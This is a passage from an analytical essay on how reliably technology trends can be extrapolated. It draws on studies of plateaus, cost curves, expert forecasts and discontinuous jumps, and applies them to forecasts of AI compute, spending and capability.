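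To avoid selection bias, we can choose technologies by a rule that ignores whether their trends continued, such as taking every one with ten years of data, and then score them all. Few collections fully meet this standard, so we also have to ask whether each one makes trends seem more or less likely to stop than they are.

### Eighteen stops in eleven series

In *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined eleven series of measurements, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the land speed record and the longest bridge span. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. Its researchers picked out the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test.

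These figures give a rough rate of stopping:

stops per year of progress = 18 ÷ (23 × 20) = 3.9%

chance of lasting t more years = e^(−0.039 × t)

A trend then has about a 68% chance of surviving ten more years and a 46% chance of surviving twenty. The formula assumes that old trends are as likely to stop as young ones, but under Lindy's law they are less likely to.

The rate is probably too high because AI Impacts collected the series as examples of trends that stopped. It also counted some doubtful cases. Two of the 18 are periods when the record energy of particle accelerators rose more slowly but didn't stop, and several others lasted only five years.

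Pauses of that length may be normal. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) tracks 204 capabilities, such as memory speed, using 1.74 million product listings from two distributors of electronic parts. The best products improved by more than about 26% in 270 of 2,449 yearly observations, or about one in nine. If such advances came at random, most five-year periods would pass without one. In a closer study of 29 capabilities, 49 of the 63 bursts of progress lasted a single year.

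If we count the accelerator slowdowns and the five-year plateaus as progress, 13 stops remain in about 500 years, or 2.6% a year. A trend's chance of lasting ten years rises to 77%, and its chance of lasting twenty rises to 59%. Even with this more generous count, a forecast that needs a trend to last twenty years has only slightly better than even odds.

Based on AI Impacts' dates, progress resumed after at least 13 of the 18 plateaus, including a 45-year halt in bridge spans and a 46-year halt in the height of structures. But the average plateau lasted 21 years, so a forecast with a 20-year horizon would usually be wrong even when the trend later recovered.

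### Forecasts scored over dozens of technologies

Economists and physicists have run much larger backtests on the cost of making things. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected prices and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer memory and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They included every suitable data set they could find. For each technology, they fitted a formula to the data up to a past date and used it to forecast later costs.

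Two simple formulas did best, with Wright's law slightly more accurate than a generalized Moore's law. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. Under the generalized Moore's law, it falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially, so a fixed percentage fall per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year.

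Among AI forecasts, extending METR's time horizon by date resembles Moore's law, and forecasting from effective compute resembles Wright's law. Both can fit the same data while compute grows steadily. If spending stops growing, only a method that counts inputs will reflect the change.

Agreement between two such methods is also weak confirmation. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when a Moore's law forecast is too high or too low, a Wright's law forecast usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount. The National Research Council advises forecasters to use a range of methods and data, but a second method adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

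Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how errors grow with the length of the forecast. They made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes in cost. They found no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test.

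In their model, each year's change in cost is a steady trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. Leaving out constants and the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next:

expected squared error = t + t² ÷ m

Here t is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend's slope. The second is larger whenever the forecast covers more years than the data. Fast growth in METR's time horizon dates from 2024, so if AI behaves like these technologies, uncertainty about the slope is the larger source of expected error in any forecast beyond about 2029.

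For solar panels, whose price fell about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes. Their full formula, which includes the carry-over, gives these errors:

| Years ahead | Expected price, as a share of today's | Typical error in price | Same error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Factor of 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 61% | Factor of 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 37% | Factor of 2.1 | 7 |
| 20 | 14% | Factor of 3.2 | 12 |

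About two outcomes in three should fall within the typical error. So even for a technology with a long and fairly steady record, a forecast that a price will reach some level in ten years can easily be off by seven years. Errors are smaller where progress is steadier, and the same calculation for transistors gives about two years.

These samples overrepresent successful technologies. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no significant improvement over their whole records, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have applied that test, because it uses later data. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining 53 were chemicals or metals. Both studies covered only products that people were already making and selling, so neither can show how often something like a fusion reactor reaches the market.

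Performance trends may also be less regular than cost trends. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) compared nine models on 25 technologies in six markets. In one of the models, performance rises in steps with waits between them. The paper found that neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, a similar rule for data storage, held for all the technologies even within one market.

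More elaborate models haven't helped much. Nagy and colleagues dropped one that combined both laws because it made large errors on new data, although it fitted past data well. M'Hamdi and Jeong added twenty measures of the product range and the manufacturers to a simple model based on past advances, and its forecasts got worse in 15 of 19 test years.

### Trends against expert judgment

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert and model forecasts from various past years with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The models' forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges included the actual cost more often. Both approaches underestimated progress in almost every case. Although the experts had been less accurate, their ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the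 models'.

Experts can also err in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were about three times too low for several decades. Published forecasts from the 1960s, such as Kahn and Wiener's, also did badly. But you can't predict an invention from a cost curve, so the two kinds of record aren't directly comparable.

Experts may do better when asked about something other than dates and costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which researchers asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much its design had to be adapted to each site. The researchers then used past data on similar technologies to turn these ratings into cost forecasts. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the forecast ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs. Similarly, the RAND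 panels of 1964 were better at ranking technologies by difficulty than at predicting when they would arrive.

### What stops a trend

AI Impacts lists likely causes of plateaus but doesn't match each plateau to a cause. A forecaster mainly needs to know which causes people could have seen beforehand.

Physical limits can often be calculated. In Farmer and Lafond's example of electricity from coal, fuel makes up about 40% of the cost, and the price of coal has had no long-term fall in 150 years. Even if power stations were free, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as it does now.

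A limit that rests on a theory can be less secure. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), physicists took a 1957 theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin (30 °C above absolute zero). In 1987 researchers found one that worked above 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was about 125. AI Impacts counts the next 27 years as a plateau.

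The nearest equivalents for AI are limits on supply. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, with electric power as the tightest constraint and chip production next. Training runs would reach that size in about 2031 if they grew from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 at the measured rate of 3.6 times a year. Limits on power and chips are therefore a weak objection to a forecast for 2028 but a strong one to any forecast that extends today's growth in compute to 2040. Companies are already looking to unusual suppliers for power, such as Boom Supersonic, which plans to sell them gas turbines.

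Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that language models would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032. That period has begun, but METR's trend has not slowed, partly because training on problems with checkable answers produces new data for code and mathematics. It produces much less for work that needs judgment.

Uneven progress of this kind can stop a trend. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney (2009) used a model to show that when some of a technology's components depend on many others, a few of them can become bottlenecks. Steady improvement then gives way to long pauses and occasional large changes. Judgment may be such a bottleneck for AI doing research, and METR's November tests had already shown it lagging.

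**The cost of the next step** is usually visible in budgets and construction schedules, as it was for tokamaks in the early 1990s. The four largest American cloud companies plan up to 1.8 times as much capital spending in 2026 as in 2025. Four more years of that growth would raise their annual spending from $740 billion to nearly $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of American GDP. Spending growth therefore has to slow within a few years, even if investors stay enthusiastic. Companies could still protect their largest training runs for a while by cutting elsewhere, since not all of this money goes to AI and training is only one of the uses.

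**Lack of demand** is harder to see, because a trend in size or speed doesn't measure it. Grace describes the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners never filled its holds, ran it at a loss for years and sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cables. About forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Royal Navy battleships had been growing along a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s, much as Stine's curve reached infinite speed in 1982. As with Concorde, an estimate of how many passengers would pay would have given the best warning.

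Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion a year, while the cloud companies' planned spending for 2026 is about eleven times that. The gap doesn't prove that demand is too small, because the cloud companies have AI revenue of their own and their data centres will last for several years. But the spending does depend on revenue growing a great deal more.

**Regulation** tends to follow a public dispute, so forecasters can often see the risk but not the date. Complaints about sonic booms began nearly twenty years before the United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, which adds to their costs but doesn't limit model size. A legal cap on training compute would directly stop its growth, but forecasters can't work out how likely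 a cap is from past compute trends.

**Diverted effort** stops trends with the least warning. Several of the plateaus AI Impacts found fell during the Second World War, when engineers had other priorities. Prices can also divert effort, since cheap fuel gives manufacturers less reason to build efficient tractors. In AI, companies have moved some of their effort from larger training runs to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The size of the largest training run could therefore level off while AI keeps improving, and a forecaster who extrapolated only from that series would wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

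### When a trend jumps instead

A method can also fail by missing a breakthrough. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers updated until 2020, examined 38 trends for sudden jumps. It measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. If a quantity has been growing by two units a year and rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

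Ten events produced a clear jump in at least one trend, equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. For example, explosives went from about half the strength of TNT by weight to about twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT by weight.

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one jump this large and clear. That is a loose upper bound on the share for trends in general, because the researchers looked for trends likely to have jumped. They gathered about ninety suggestions, many in reply to public requests (AI Impacts 2019). The forum post *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate sample in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big jump. Its author guessed that a closer look would confirm about a third of those 12 as large and clear, or 8% of the sample.

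Such jumps are rare. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of one each year, compared with about 4% for a stop. Over twenty years, the chances are about 2% for a jump and 54% for a stop. The comparison is uneven because a five-year pause counted as a stop, while a jump had to equal a century's progress. Counting every jump of ten years' progress or more, even the doubtful ones, raises the total from 14 to 88 and the rate to very roughly 0.6% a year. Both collections overstate how often the events they record happen, but a forecaster extending a trend still has more reason to worry about a stop than a jump.

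A jump often marks the start of faster growth. Grace found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. A forecaster who expected the old rate to resume after the 1987 discovery would have been wrong for the next few years.

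The study included two AI trends, the ratings of chess programs and the error rates of image-recognition systems. Neither jumped ahead by as much as ten years of progress. Grace notes that two trends are too few to generalize from.

Some jumps were predictable from another trend. Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years but couldn't fly far enough. When their range reached the width of the ocean, a single flight made the fastest crossing about four times as fast. Missiles caused a similar jump in the speed of military delivery in 1957. People could have foreseen these jumps by following the range of aeroplanes and rockets, but not by extending the earlier speed records.

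AI could produce jumps of this kind in measures of deployment. If an agent can do most of a job but fails at one necessary part, employers may still need a person for the whole job, and the number of jobs that AI does alone will stay near zero. When the agent gets good enough at that part, the number could rise quickly even though no ability has improved suddenly. A forecaster would need to track the part the agent does worst to predict this, and benchmarks may not measure that part.
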